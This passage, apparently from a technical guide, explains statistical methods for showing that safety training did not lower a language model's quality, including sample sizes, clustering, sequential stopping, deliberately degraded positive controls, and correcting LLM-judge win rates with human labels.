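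The number of changed answers also varies between comparisons on the same benchmark. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) calculates a separate smallest detectable difference for each comparison, and finds a 3.0-point gain more informative than a 3.5-point one because fewer answers changed. When very few answers change, the formulas above become unreliable and the developer should use an exact test. In *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), which compares AI agents on 60 tasks, the outcomes of at least six tasks had to change, all in the same direction, for the result to be significant. A true improvement on 5% of tasks would reach that threshold only about 7.9% of the time, and detecting it reliably would take 157 tasks.

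Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose result is unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved a set of 12,032 questions while keeping more than 85% of the changes caused by two kinds of compression. The method is riskier for safety training, because the safety-trained model may refuse a question that the original model always answers correctly. Dropping questions would also mean recalculating the margin, since the same number of lost answers is a larger share of a smaller set.

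A win rate is already paired, because each verdict compares two answers to the same prompt. When the models are close,

s² ≈ (1 − t) / 4

where t is the share of ties. With 20% ties, the 1,720 prompts fall to about 1,370. Han and Kim's judges called between 11.6% and 22.1% of pairs ties after judging both orders, so a developer could expect a saving of about that size.

Ties reduce the number of prompts needed only if the tied answers are equally good. If the judge calls ties at random on 20% of pairs, the measured difference between the models is only 80% of the true difference. The margin on the judge's win rate shrinks by the same factor, and the required number of prompts rises to 1,720 / 0.8, or about 2,150.

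Using a two-sample formula on win rates causes the opposite error. In the invented comparison, the safety-trained model won 48.5% and the original 51.5%. If the developer treats these as results from two independent groups of 805, the p-value is 0.23 instead of 0.39. Both percentages come from the same verdicts, so when one rises the other falls, and the gap between them is noisier than it would be if the groups were independent.

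### Leaderboards with too few questions

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) checks whether public leaderboards have enough questions to support their rankings. For each pair of models, it calculates how many questions a paired test needs to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power, and calls the pair unresolved if the benchmark has fewer.

The first set of data covers five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, which gives 40 comparisons. All seven comparisons with a gap of 2 points or less were unresolved, as were four of the ten with a gap between 2 and 5 points. All the larger gaps were resolved. Before-and-after comparisons often involve gaps of 2 points or less, so developers should expect a typical benchmark to be too small to resolve them.

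The difference between an unresolved pair of models can still be statistically significant, because Kotawala's threshold is about 2.8 standard errors and the usual one is 1.96. For example, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, about half the number needed to resolve a difference that small. One standard test gave a p-value of 0.049 and another gave 0.054.

On the same data, an unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as paired tests. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula assumes paired data, and Miller recommends pairing wherever practical. The comparison therefore shows how much pairing reduces the number of questions needed, and isn't evidence against Miller's method.

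Kotawala also warns about a shortcut that gives half the correct number of questions. Suppose two models score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.30 between their results. A paired test needs 1,028 questions. Someone might instead take the answer from a calculator for unpaired data and multiply it by 1 − 0.30 to allow for pairing. If the calculator gives 736, the result is 515. This is too low because 736 allows for the variance of only one model's score, while the difference between two scores includes the variance of both.

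Kotawala reports this problem for three common tools, including the R package pwr. This appears to be wrong for pwr's two-sample function, which uses the standard formula and gives 1,471 per group. Multiplying 1,471 by 0.70 gives about 1,030, which is correct. But a one-sample calculation gives 736, and it is easy to choose that menu option by mistake. Using the variance of the per-prompt differences avoids the problem.

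### Related prompts

The formulas so far treat every prompt as an independent draw from the kinds of request the claim covers. Prompts about the same document, or variations on one template, tend to produce similar results, so each extra one adds less information. If prompts come in groups of k and the correlation between scores within a group is ρ, the required number grows by the design effect:

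design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

If the 805 prompts covered 161 topics with five prompts each, and ρ were 0.2, the design effect would be 1.8. The set would then be as informative as about 447 independent prompts, and a test with a 3-point margin would need about 3,090 prompts instead of 1,720. Arena-Hard has two prompts per topic, so the same correlation would give a design effect of only 1.2.

Real design effects can be much larger. Miller found that accounting for shared passages roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran 36 programming tasks 13 times each, giving 468 pairs of results per model. Its design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4. With a design effect of 12.4, the 468 pairs give only about as much information as 38 independent pairs.

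Kotawala examined how clustering by subject affects model comparisons on MMLU-Pro, whose 12,032 questions fall into 14 subjects. When the questions were treated as independent, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were unresolved. Allowing for clustering raised that to six. The models ranked fourth and fifth differed by 6.6 points, a gap that would take 432 questions to detect if the questions were independent. Because the gap came largely from particular subjects, detecting it would take 13,621 once clustering was taken into account.

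Whether to make this correction depends on the claim. If the developer says quality is unchanged on these 14 subjects, in these proportions, the subjects are fixed and the first calculation is adequate. If the claim is about knowledge in general, the 14 subjects are a small sample, and adding more questions on the same subjects won't help much. The choice of groups also matters. When Kotawala grouped questions by difficulty instead, all nine gaps were unresolved.

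### Errors that remain with more prompts

A larger sample does not correct a judge's bias and can make a wrong conclusion more likely. If a length bonus hides part of a 5-point loss, so that the measured long-run win rate is 48.5%, the model has a 21% chance of wrongly passing a test with a 3-point margin on 805 prompts and a 91% chance on 10,000.

The wording of the judge's instructions can have a similar effect, because every prompt shares it. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges decide whether AI agents had followed a safety policy, then rewrote the policy without changing its meaning. They planned for 300 cases from one benchmark, which gave them more than 85% power to detect a 5-point rise in changed verdicts. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond those that changed on an identical rerun. One stronger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, showed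 no such excess. These were verdicts on safety, but a developer can run the same check on a quality judge by repeating the comparison with two or three equivalent sets of instructions. If the win rate moves by 2 points between them, a confidence interval of ±1 point is misleadingly narrow.

A single training run limits the claim in another way. Two runs of the same method can produce slightly different models, because the order of the examples and other random choices vary. If the resulting win rates have a standard deviation of τ between runs, the standard error for the method as a whole is

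√(s²/N + τ²/R)

where R is the number of runs and N is the total number of prompts, divided equally among the runs so that no two runs share a prompt. If τ is 1.5 points and there is only one run, the standard error can never fall below 1.5 points, however many prompts the developer adds.

A developer releasing one particular model can ignore variation between training runs, because the claim is about that model. A paper proposing a training method has to account for it and estimate τ, which is impossible from one run and imprecise from a few. With three runs, the multiplier for a one-sided 95% bound is 2.92 instead of 1.645, and with five it is 2.13. In this example, variation between runs alone would put the bound about 2.5 points below the average with three runs and 1.4 points below it with five.

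### Power calculated from the result

After a null result, researchers often calculate "observed power", the power their test would have had if the true difference equalled the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended some form of power calculation after the experiment. They showed that observed power adds nothing to the p-value, because the p-value alone determines it.

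The invented comparison has a p-value of 0.39, which corresponds to an observed power of about 14%. Any two-sided test of this kind with that p-value would have the same observed power, whether it used 80 prompts or 80,000. A result at the 5% threshold has an observed power of about 50%, and a null result always falls below that. Researchers therefore can't use observed power to argue that a test with a null result was powerful.

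A related practice is to calculate the smallest detectable difference after the test and treat it as an upper limit on the true difference. Hoenig and Heisey show that this fails too. For example, two tests could both find a win rate of 48.5%, one with 805 prompts and the other with 4,000. Neither result differs significantly from 50%, but the larger test gives stronger evidence of a loss, with a p-value of 0.06 instead of 0.39. This practice would treat the larger test as better evidence that the models are equal, because it could detect a smaller difference. The larger test does rule out a loss of 3 points, since its lower bound is 47.2%. The confidence interval shows both the evidence of a loss and the limit on its size, without a power calculation.

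Requiring a null result as well as high power can also make it harder to show that a loss is small as the number of prompts grows, when more data should make it easier. For example, a win rate of 48.5% on 10,000 prompts is significantly below 50% and so fails this requirement, although it passes a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin.

*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of drift in language models' stored memories, shows why the confidence interval is enough to interpret a null result. One comparison on 172 items found a difference of 0.009, and the paper estimated that the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. It correctly concluded that the result was consistent with both no effect and an effect too small to detect. The 95% interval, from −0.014 to 0.033, already showed this because it includes both zero and small nonzero differences.

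Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) notes that criticism of observed power shouldn't extend to every power calculation done after the data are in. For example, a reader can work out that 805 prompts gave an unharmed model a 52% chance of passing with a 3-point margin. That figure uses the margin and the sample size, not the observed win rate. It describes how good the plan was, but the reader needs the interval to judge what the results support.

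### Stopping when the result looks good

The formulas also assume that the developer fixes N in advance. Suppose training has caused a 5-point loss, and the developer plans to use 805 prompts but looks at the results after the first 100. If the difference isn't significant, the developer stops and reports that quality is unchanged. This happens 83% of the time, whereas the full test would have found no significant difference only 19% of the time.

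A non-inferiority test gives some protection against using too few prompts, since a small sample rarely passes. But checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first pass raises the error rate. With five equally spaced checks, a model whose quality loss equals the margin passes about 13% of the time instead of 5%. Adding prompts only after a failed test also raises the error rate.

An ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen beforehand. Developers who want to stop early can instead use a confidence sequence, as *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) does. This is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, so developers can check the results after every prompt and stop at any point. For a non-inferiority claim, they could stop once the lower end of the interval is above 50 − m.

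*CELEUS* (2026) uses a related tool called an e-process, which works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The developer starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new result at odds that give no expected profit if the null hypothesis is true. The developer can reject the null hypothesis as soon as the money reaches 20 units. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of this ever happening, and so of wrongly rejecting it, is at most 5%.

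A test that is valid at every sample size lets a developer stop sooner if the result is clear, but the developer has to be prepared to collect more data when it is close. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that such a test needed 2.15 times as many questions as a test with a fixed sample size.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes using Bayesian methods and stopping when the estimate is precise enough. The posterior distribution depends on the prior and the data, not on the reason for stopping, but this doesn't guarantee a 5% error rate over many comparisons. When the win rate is near 50%, stopping on precision is nearly the same as fixing the number of prompts in advance, because the width of the interval depends mostly on that number and the tie rate. Without ties, a 95% interval of ±3 points takes about 1,070 prompts, whichever model is ahead.

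Stopping early requires the prompts to be in random order. If the easy prompts come first, the developer may stop before reaching those where the safety-trained model does worse. The open-source evaluation framework Inspect can shuffle the prompts, but *Knowing When to Stop* notes that this option is off by default.

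## Showing that the comparison would have detected a loss

Passing a non-inferiority test supports a claim about quality only if the comparison could have detected a loss. To check this, a developer can make a version of the model that is worse by a known amount and run it through the same comparison. Drug regulators worked out the reasoning behind this check long ago.

### Assay sensitivity

The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance for drug regulators in the US, Europe and Japan, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a trial finds no difference between a new drug and a standard one, both may have worked, or both may have failed because many patients skipped their pills or never had the disease.

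Mistakes like these shrink the measured difference between treatments, so a company trying to show that its drug beats a placebo has a strong reason to be careful. The same mistakes help a company trying to show that its drug is no worse than another. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) warns that "sloppiness" pushes such trials towards a false finding of non-inferiority. Under US regulations since 1985, the report of a trial meant to show similarity should therefore assess whether the trial could have detected a difference.

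Companies usually argue this by pointing to earlier trials in which the standard drug reliably beat a placebo, and showing that the new trial was similar and carefully run. This doesn't work for conditions such as depression, where even good trials often fail to distinguish effective drugs from placebos. A more direct solution is to add a placebo group to the new trial and check that the standard drug beats the placebo.

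Testing whether safety training left a model's quality unchanged is most like running a trial to show that a drug does not have a particular side effect. According to the FDA's 2001 guidance, such a trial should ordinarily include another treatment that does cause the side effect. If the trial finds no side effect in patients on that treatment either, it could not have detected one in patients on the new drug.

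### A coin toss can pass a non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test is hard to pass with too few prompts, but it does not protect against a judge that guesses. If the judge tosses a coin and the margin is 3 points, the safety-trained model has a 52% chance of passing on 805 prompts and a 99.5% chance on 5,000, regardless of how the training affected its quality.

In a drug trial, some kinds of careless measurement add variance, which widens the confidence interval and makes non-inferiority harder to show. Win rates lack this safeguard. When the win rate is near 50% and there are no ties, the standard deviation of a verdict is about 0.5 whether the judge reads the answers carefully or guesses, so guessing doesn't widen the interval, and ties make it narrower.

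Bugs in the script that runs the comparison can also hide a loss. If the script loaded the original model's answers twice by mistake, the win rate would be near 50%. The same might happen if it cut off long answers before the part that contains the errors.

### Ways to worsen a model on purpose

A positive control, the equivalent of the treatment with the side effect, is a deliberately worsened model that goes through the same comparison as the safety-trained one. The prompts, judge, instructions, answer order, tie rule and analysis must stay the same. Mixing the control pairs with the real ones ensures that the judge handles both under the same conditions.

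*GAUGE* (2026), a study of automated judges for AI agents, ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations whose relative quality was known in advance. Some were degraded in ways that broke the agent's ability to complete tasks without making its language less fluent. The degraded configurations averaged 0.05 on a score that did not depend on a language model, and the others averaged 0.65, so a judge that failed to rank the degraded ones last was clearly wrong.

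A developer has several ways to produce the damage:

| Method | What the developer knows about the loss | Resemblance to harm from safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Insert errors into answers | The place and kind of every error | Good for missing details and wrong steps |
| Use a smaller model | Little until people or checkable tests measure it | Fair for lost reasoning ability, but style and knowledge change too |
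| Compress the model heavily | Little until people or checkable tests measure it | Poor, because errors are scattered and the text may become garbled |
| Use a weaker model's answers on some prompts | The exact share of prompts, but not how much worse each answer is | Good if the weaker model has the expected kind of damage |

The best source of weaker answers is a model that safety training has already damaged, such as Huang and colleagues' reasoning model after DirectRefusal training. That model's loss is too easy to notice, so the developer can use its answers on a random 10% of prompts and the original model's on the rest. If careful raters prefer the damaged model's answer only 20% of the time, the true preference rate falls from 50% to 47%, a 3-point loss.

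Inserting errors gives more control over the kind of damage. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests whether judges follow the reasoning in mathematical solutions. For each of 720 solutions, it pairs an untouched copy with four damaged ones, each with a different type of error. A script shifts a number by one or two, changes a digit or swaps two digits, so that the wrong number looks plausible. For other kinds of error, a language model has to write the edits, and people then have to check that each one makes the answer worse.

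Most experiments of this kind compare an edited answer with the unedited version. The texts are otherwise identical, so a judge can find the error by looking for the difference. Answers from before and after safety training differ in wording throughout, which probably makes errors harder to spot. A developer should therefore generate a second answer from the original model, introduce the error into that one, and compare it with the first.

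The damage also shouldn't make the answer easy to reject for its style. If the developer worsens answers by cutting sentences, a judge that favors long answers will prefer the originals even if it fails to detect the missing content. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) includes a test that instead pads an answer with repeated sentences, so the worse version is longer. A small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, preferred the padded version in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones, although the test used only ten original answers per language. If safety training adds length or caveats, the damaged answers need them too. Otherwise the control can't show whether the judge's preference for that style would hide a loss in quality.

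### A worked control

In an invented control, the developer has the original model answer the 805 prompts twice. In the second set, the developer replaces about 10% of the answers, 80 in all, with answers that careful raters would always reject. The raters have no overall preference on the other 90%, so the true preference rate for the second set is

0.90 × 50% + 0.10 × 0% = 45%

A judge with a discrimination J of 0.6 should report 60% of that 5-point loss, giving a win rate of 47%. The developer can repeat this with other shares:

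| Answers replaced | True preference rate | Judge with J = 0.6 | Judge with J = 0.2 | Judge that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 47.5% | 48.5% | 49.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 45% | 47% | 49% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | 44% | 48% | 50% |
| 40% | 30% | 38% | 46% | 50% |

If we plot the measured loss against the known loss, the points for each judge lie on a line with slope J, apart from chance variation. We can also use the 5% row to interpret the original invented comparison. If one answer in 20 had become useless, we would expect a win rate of 48.5% from a judge with a J of 0.6.

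If the control with 10% of the answers replaced scores 50%, the developer can't use the comparison to support a claim of unchanged quality, because a safety-trained model with a 5-point loss might get the same result. But in a single control on 805 prompts, a judge with a J of 0.6 would report 50% or more about 4% of the time by chance. Distinguishing that judge's expected result of 47% from 50% with 80% power takes about 1,720 prompts.

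The developer knows which answers are bad, so it can check the judge faster by looking only at those 80 prompts. A judge with a J of 0.6 should pick the good answer on about 64 of them, and a judge that guesses should pick it on about 40. If the judge picks the good answer on 40, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 39% to 61%. Its J on these prompts is then at most about 0.2, and a 5-point loss would lower its win rate by only about 1 point. In that case the developer needs a better judge, or needs to give this one reference answers. If the judge picks the good answer on 64 but the overall win rate is still 50%, the cause is chance or a fault elsewhere in the comparison, and the developer should check the script and run the control again.

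Khomiakov and Frellsen (2026), in *Noise-Response Calibration*, propose a formal test of this relationship. They add increasing amounts of noise to a model's input, measure its performance five times at each level, and fit a straight line:

performance = β₀ + β₁ × noise + error

The model passes if β₁ is significantly below zero. GPT-5-mini passed on all four sets of text but on only 49 of 138 sets of tabular data. It was classifying the data rather than comparing answers, so these results don't show how well it would judge quality. The test is also too lenient for a before-and-after claim. Given enough prompts, a judge with a J of 0.2 would have a significant slope even though it would measure only a fifth of any loss, so the developer should report the size of the slope with its confidence interval.

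### How often judges notice deliberate damage

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, produced the best-known early test. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer 500 prompts and then introduce specific kinds of error into the answers. People checked every edit. With 516 harmless changes, such as paraphrases, this gave 2,400 edited answers. These are the results with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, using the best instructions for each format:

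| Edit | Two answers compared | One answer marked alone | One answer marked against a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in long-form writing | 36% noticed | 43% noticed | 74% noticed |
| Factual errors | 58% noticed | 46% noticed | 89% noticed |
| Failures to follow instructions | 39% noticed | 43% noticed | 51% noticed |
| Reasoning errors | 68% noticed | 75% noticed | 96% noticed |
| Harmless changes | 28% penalised | 29% penalised | 37% penalised |

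In the pairwise column, a tie counts as a missed error. A wrong verdict is worse than a tie because it cancels a correct one, so a developer needs both rates to calculate J. The judges sometimes described an error in their explanations without lowering the mark, so reading the explanations can reveal a few of the missed errors.

The reference was the original, unedited answer, which made the errors much easier to find. References for real prompts are less likely to match the answer so closely.

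Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, found that judges detect completely wrong answers more reliably than partly wrong ones. They labelled the errors in a small model's answers to trivia questions and gave the judges the correct answers. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were not specific enough, such as "Edward" for Edward VI. Llama-3 70B rejected 96.6% and 23.3% respectively.

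Safety training may make answers less usable or less complete, as in Yoon and colleagues' comparison, rather than completely wrong. A control built from completely wrong answers, like the invented one above, will therefore overstate the judge's ability to notice such a loss.

More recent experiments vary the amount of damage. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took reference answers to 100 questions and made five versions of each, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its facts changed. At the mildest level of damage, an answer about US Independence Day might have only the date wrong. Six small and mid-sized open models then scored these versions against the references.

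The correlation between the amount of damage and the judge's score ranged from −0.62 to −0.74, where −1 would mean that the score falls in a perfect straight line as damage increases. A method that checks each claim in an answer separately did better, at −0.87 with GPT-4o-mini. Its average score fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2, while the scores from one specialised judge, Prometheus 2, changed much less. Checking claims may therefore be more sensitive to factual losses than asking for an overall mark.

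*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) uses tasks with five requirements and compares answers that meet different numbers of them. When the answers differed by one requirement, Llama-8B preferred the better answer 61% of the time, Qwen-32B 94% and Qwen-14B 100%. When they differed by five, all three judges always preferred the better answer. These figures are rough because there were only ten tasks, but they show that a developer has to include small amounts of damage in the control, since all three judges would have looked perfect if tested only on the largest difference.

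Better detection can come with more false alarms. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) inserts faults into records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. In one set-up, gpt-oss 120B detected 96% of the faults with a false-alarm rate of 14%, while the smaller gpt-oss 20B detected 71% with a rate of 1%. A majority vote of the study's judges detected 87%.

These detection rates are mostly higher than those from 2024, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to measure progress. *MAWILE* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing judges, found that sensitivity to damage depends on both the judge and the task. A developer therefore can't use a detection rate from another study in place of a control.

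### Comparing the original model with itself

A judge that objects to everything will catch every error. When Doddapaneni and colleagues used Llama-3-70B as a judge and gave it reference answers, it noticed at least 95% of each kind of error but gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, prove that we can't interpret a judge's sensitivity to real changes without knowing how it reacts to irrelevant ones.

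The simplest opposite control is to have the original model answer every prompt twice, label one set of answers "safety-trained" and run the whole comparison. The win rate should be 50% on average, and with 805 prompts it will fall between about 46.5% and 53.5% in 95% of runs. A result well outside that range suggests a fault in the procedure, such as always putting one set first or using a different system prompt or length limit for each set.

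When both sets of answers come from the same model, a result of 50% shows little about the judge, because picking at random would also give about 50%. This control can't reveal a length bias either, since the two sets have about the same range of lengths. To test for length bias, the developer needs pairs of equally good answers that differ in presentation, including length.

Improving a judge's result on one control can worsen its result on another. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* reports that stricter instructions reduced Qwen-32B's false preferences between equally good answers from 25.8% to zero. But they also reduced its detection of the smallest quality difference from 94% to 50%, because it called the remaining pairs ties. After any change to the judge's instructions, the developer has to run both kinds of control again.

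### Losses missing from the control

A control shows only whether the judge can detect the kinds of loss included in that control. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, the benchmark's original grading program detected 91% of the inserted faults overall but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A developer whose control contained only the other faults would have thought the grader almost perfect. Combining a rule-based checker with the majority vote of the language models detected 97% of the faults, so adding a different type of check can catch some faults that would otherwise be missed.

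The developer should choose the damage to match the harm that safety training might cause. For a medical assistant, one control could omit warnings about drug interactions, another could contain errors in dose calculations, and a third could include needless refusals. If the judge notices the refusals but not the missing warnings, the developer can make a claim about refusals but not about the completeness of medical advice. Some losses are hard to produce on purpose. KC's edits, for example, don't cover subtle factual errors or made-up claims that read fluently.

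Even if a control has the right kind of damage, its J may not apply to the safety-trained model, because the judge may be less accurate on that model's answers. For example, the judge might notice when an answer in the original model's plain style omits a drug interaction, but overlook the same omission among the safety-trained model's caveats. A control made from the original model's answers would then overstate the judge's sensitivity. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) explains that human labels on a sample of answers from both versions can be used to estimate this difference in accuracy.

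## Correcting the judge with human labels

A positive control shows how the judge handles damage the developer introduced on purpose. To learn how the judge errs on the real answers, the developer needs people to compare some of the same pairs. The pairs with both a judge verdict and a trusted human label form a calibration set, which the developer can use to estimate the true preference rate from the judge's win rate.

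### Two corrections

Suppose the developer extends the invented comparison to 4,800 prompts. Careful raters compare the answers to 400 of them, chosen at random, and neither the raters nor the judge call any ties:

| | Judge prefers safety-trained | Judge prefers original | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raters prefer safety-trained** | 152 | 38 | 190 |
| **Raters prefer original** | 42 | 168 | 210 |

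The judge is right on 80% of the prompts in each row, so its accuracies p and q are both 0.8 and J is 0.6. On the other 4,400 prompts, it picks the safety-trained model 48.5% of the time.

The older correction takes the formula for the judge's win rate w and solves it for the true preference rate π:

π = (w + q − 1) / J

Here that gives (0.485 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6, or 47.5%. This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models and calculates intervals that include the uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the win rate it reports.

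Prediction-powered inference doesn't need the error rates. It takes the judge's win rate on the unlabelled prompts and adds the average gap between raters and judge on the labelled ones:

π = w + (h − c)

On the calibration set, the raters' win rate, h, is 47.5%, and the judge's, c, is 48.5% (194 out of 400). The estimate is therefore 48.5 + (47.5 − 48.5), which is again 47.5%. The same formula works for average marks and for win rates that count ties as half a win.

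A refined version, called PPI++, adds a weight λ for the judge:

π = h + λ(w − c)

Setting λ to 0 means the developer uses only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives the plain version. When preferences are close to even, the best value of λ is about J × n / (n + m), where m is the number of labelled prompts and n is the number of unlabelled ones, which comes to 0.55 here.

All these methods give 47.5% in this example because the judge's win rate happens to be the same on both sets of prompts. Their precision differs a lot:

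| Method | Estimate | Standard error | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's 4,400 verdicts, uncorrected | 48.5% | 0.75 points | 47.3% |
| 400 human labels alone | 47.5% | 2.50 points | 43.4% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 47.5% | 3.56 points | 41.6% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 47.5% | 2.36 points | 43.6% |
| PPI++ | 47.5% | 2.05 points | 44.1% |

With a 3-point margin, the lower bound has to be above 47%. The uncorrected verdicts pass, but only because the calculation treats them as the raters' own preferences. The other methods all give lower bounds well below 47%.

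The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than the human labels alone, even though it uses 4,400 extra verdicts. It uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors and ignores what they show directly about which model people prefer. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that even plain prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for win-or-lose verdicts and randomly chosen labels, no unbiased method has a smaller variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight.

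### When the corrections fail

The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by J, so its estimate is unstable when the judge is poor. If J is 0.1, a chance error of 1 point in the judge's win rate becomes an error of 10 points in the estimate, which can even fall below 0% or above 100%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that if J is zero, the judge's verdicts contain no information about the true rate and the formula is undefined.

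Plain prediction-powered inference fails less severely. When preferences are close to even and the judge is right less than 75% of the time, it is less precise than using the human labels alone. PPI++ avoids this by giving a poor judge a weight near zero, although that weight is uncertain when there are few human labels.

Prediction-powered inference depends heavily on how the developer picks the prompts for labelling. Suppose a developer asks raters to check only the prompts on which the judge preferred the original model, to see whether those losses were real. The invented calibration set has 206 of these, and the raters overturn the judge's verdict on 38, or 18%. Adding that 18-point gap to the judge's win rate would give an estimate of 67% for a model that raters prefer 47.5% of the time. The developer can sample some kinds of prompt more heavily, but must then weight each label to correct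 for the imbalance.

Choosing which prompts to label based on the labels collected so far causes a similar problem. Most work on prediction-powered inference assumes that this choice does not depend on the preferences already observed, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). The paper develops a version for rankings that allows this dependence.

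Rogan-Gladen is more flexible in that the calibration set can contain a different mix of wins and losses from the full comparison, as long as the judge's accuracy depends only on which answer is better. A developer could, for example, label extra pairs that the safety-trained model seems likely to lose. The accuracy condition is difficult to meet because judges are usually less accurate on hard prompts.

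The developer also has to keep the calibration set separate from any data used to improve the judge. If someone rewrites the judge's instructions after reading its disagreements with the raters, the judge will be more accurate on the calibration prompts than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

When there are very few human labels, ruling out implausible error rates for the judge can help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* estimates the judge's error rates and the model's failure rate together, keeping the error rates within ranges calculated from the labels. This lowered the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9% compared with methods that treat all prompts alike. A version that groups prompts by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The method reduces variance but adds some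 bias, so a developer using it for a 3-point margin should first check that the bias is much smaller than 3 points.

### Moving the pass mark

Instead of correcting the win rate, a developer can correct the threshold that it has to beat. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this for claims that a model's failure rate is below some limit. For a win rate with margin m, the judge's expected win rate when the true loss exactly equals the margin is

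(1 − q) + J × (0.5 − m)

which is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.47, or 48.2%, in the invented comparison. The developer then adds an allowance for chance, which covers both the judge's win rate and the estimates of p and q. With 400 labels and 4,400 verdicts the allowance is 3.5 points, so the safety-trained model would have to win 51.7% of the judge's verdicts to pass. An uncorrected test on the same verdicts would need only 48.2%. (The two calculations share the figure 48.2% by coincidence.)

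Feng and colleagues prove that the test keeps the rate of false passes close to the chosen level, and they show when it has more power than a test on human labels alone. With unlimited verdicts and preferences close to even, the judge needs a J above about 0.71, which means being right more than 85% of the time. A judge with a J of 0.6 falls short of this, so the developer would do better to test the 400 human labels alone.

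Feng and colleagues found that prediction-powered methods were usually more powerful than the corrected threshold in experiments on toxic comments and harmful answers. They still consider their approach useful because it makes the judge's error rates explicit, which helps in choosing a judge. A version of their test that was given the exact error rates beat every practical method, so much of the loss of power from using an imperfect judge comes from having to estimate those rates.

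### How many labels a judge can save

However many verdicts the developer collects, the human labels limit the precision. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can stretch a set of labels by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. For win rates close to 50% and a judge that errs equally in both directions, ρ equals J. A non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin, 80% power and no true loss needs about 1,720 human labels without a judge. With unlimited verdicts it needs:

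| Judge's accuracy | J | Human labels needed | Labels stretched by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 1,650 | 1.04 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 1,100 | 1.6 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 880 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 620 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 330 | 5.3 |

The judge with a J of 0.6 therefore reduces the number of human labels needed by about a third. This assumes an unlimited number of prompts, but with 10,000 in total the developer would need about 1,170 labels, so collecting more verdicts would hardly reduce that number.

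Dorner and colleagues' stricter limit is that a judge can at most halve the number of labels needed. It applies when the judge agrees with the reference at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test gives a good answer. For example, if a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's marks are right 88% of the time, the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed, because the model's mistakes are rare and many of the answers the judge marks as wrong are actually right.

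This condition doesn't hold for a win rate close to 50%, because the "score" of the model under test is then about 50% and any useful judge agrees with raters more often than that. For a before-and-after comparison of pairs, the developer should use the general formula, which allows larger savings in human labels if the judge is good. In practice, the savings have been modest. When GPT-4 judged pairs of answers from MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the savings factor came close to two for some models but never reached it.

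They also describe several ways to exceed the twofold limit. If judging is much easier than answering, the judge can be more accurate than the model under test. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make the human labels worth up to four times as many, and a specialised judge with plenty of training data might achieve this. Dividing prompts into groups and correcting each group separately can also help, although it rarely more than doubled the value of the labels in their tests of strong models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts consistently improved efficiency, but it still less than doubled the value of the labels when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

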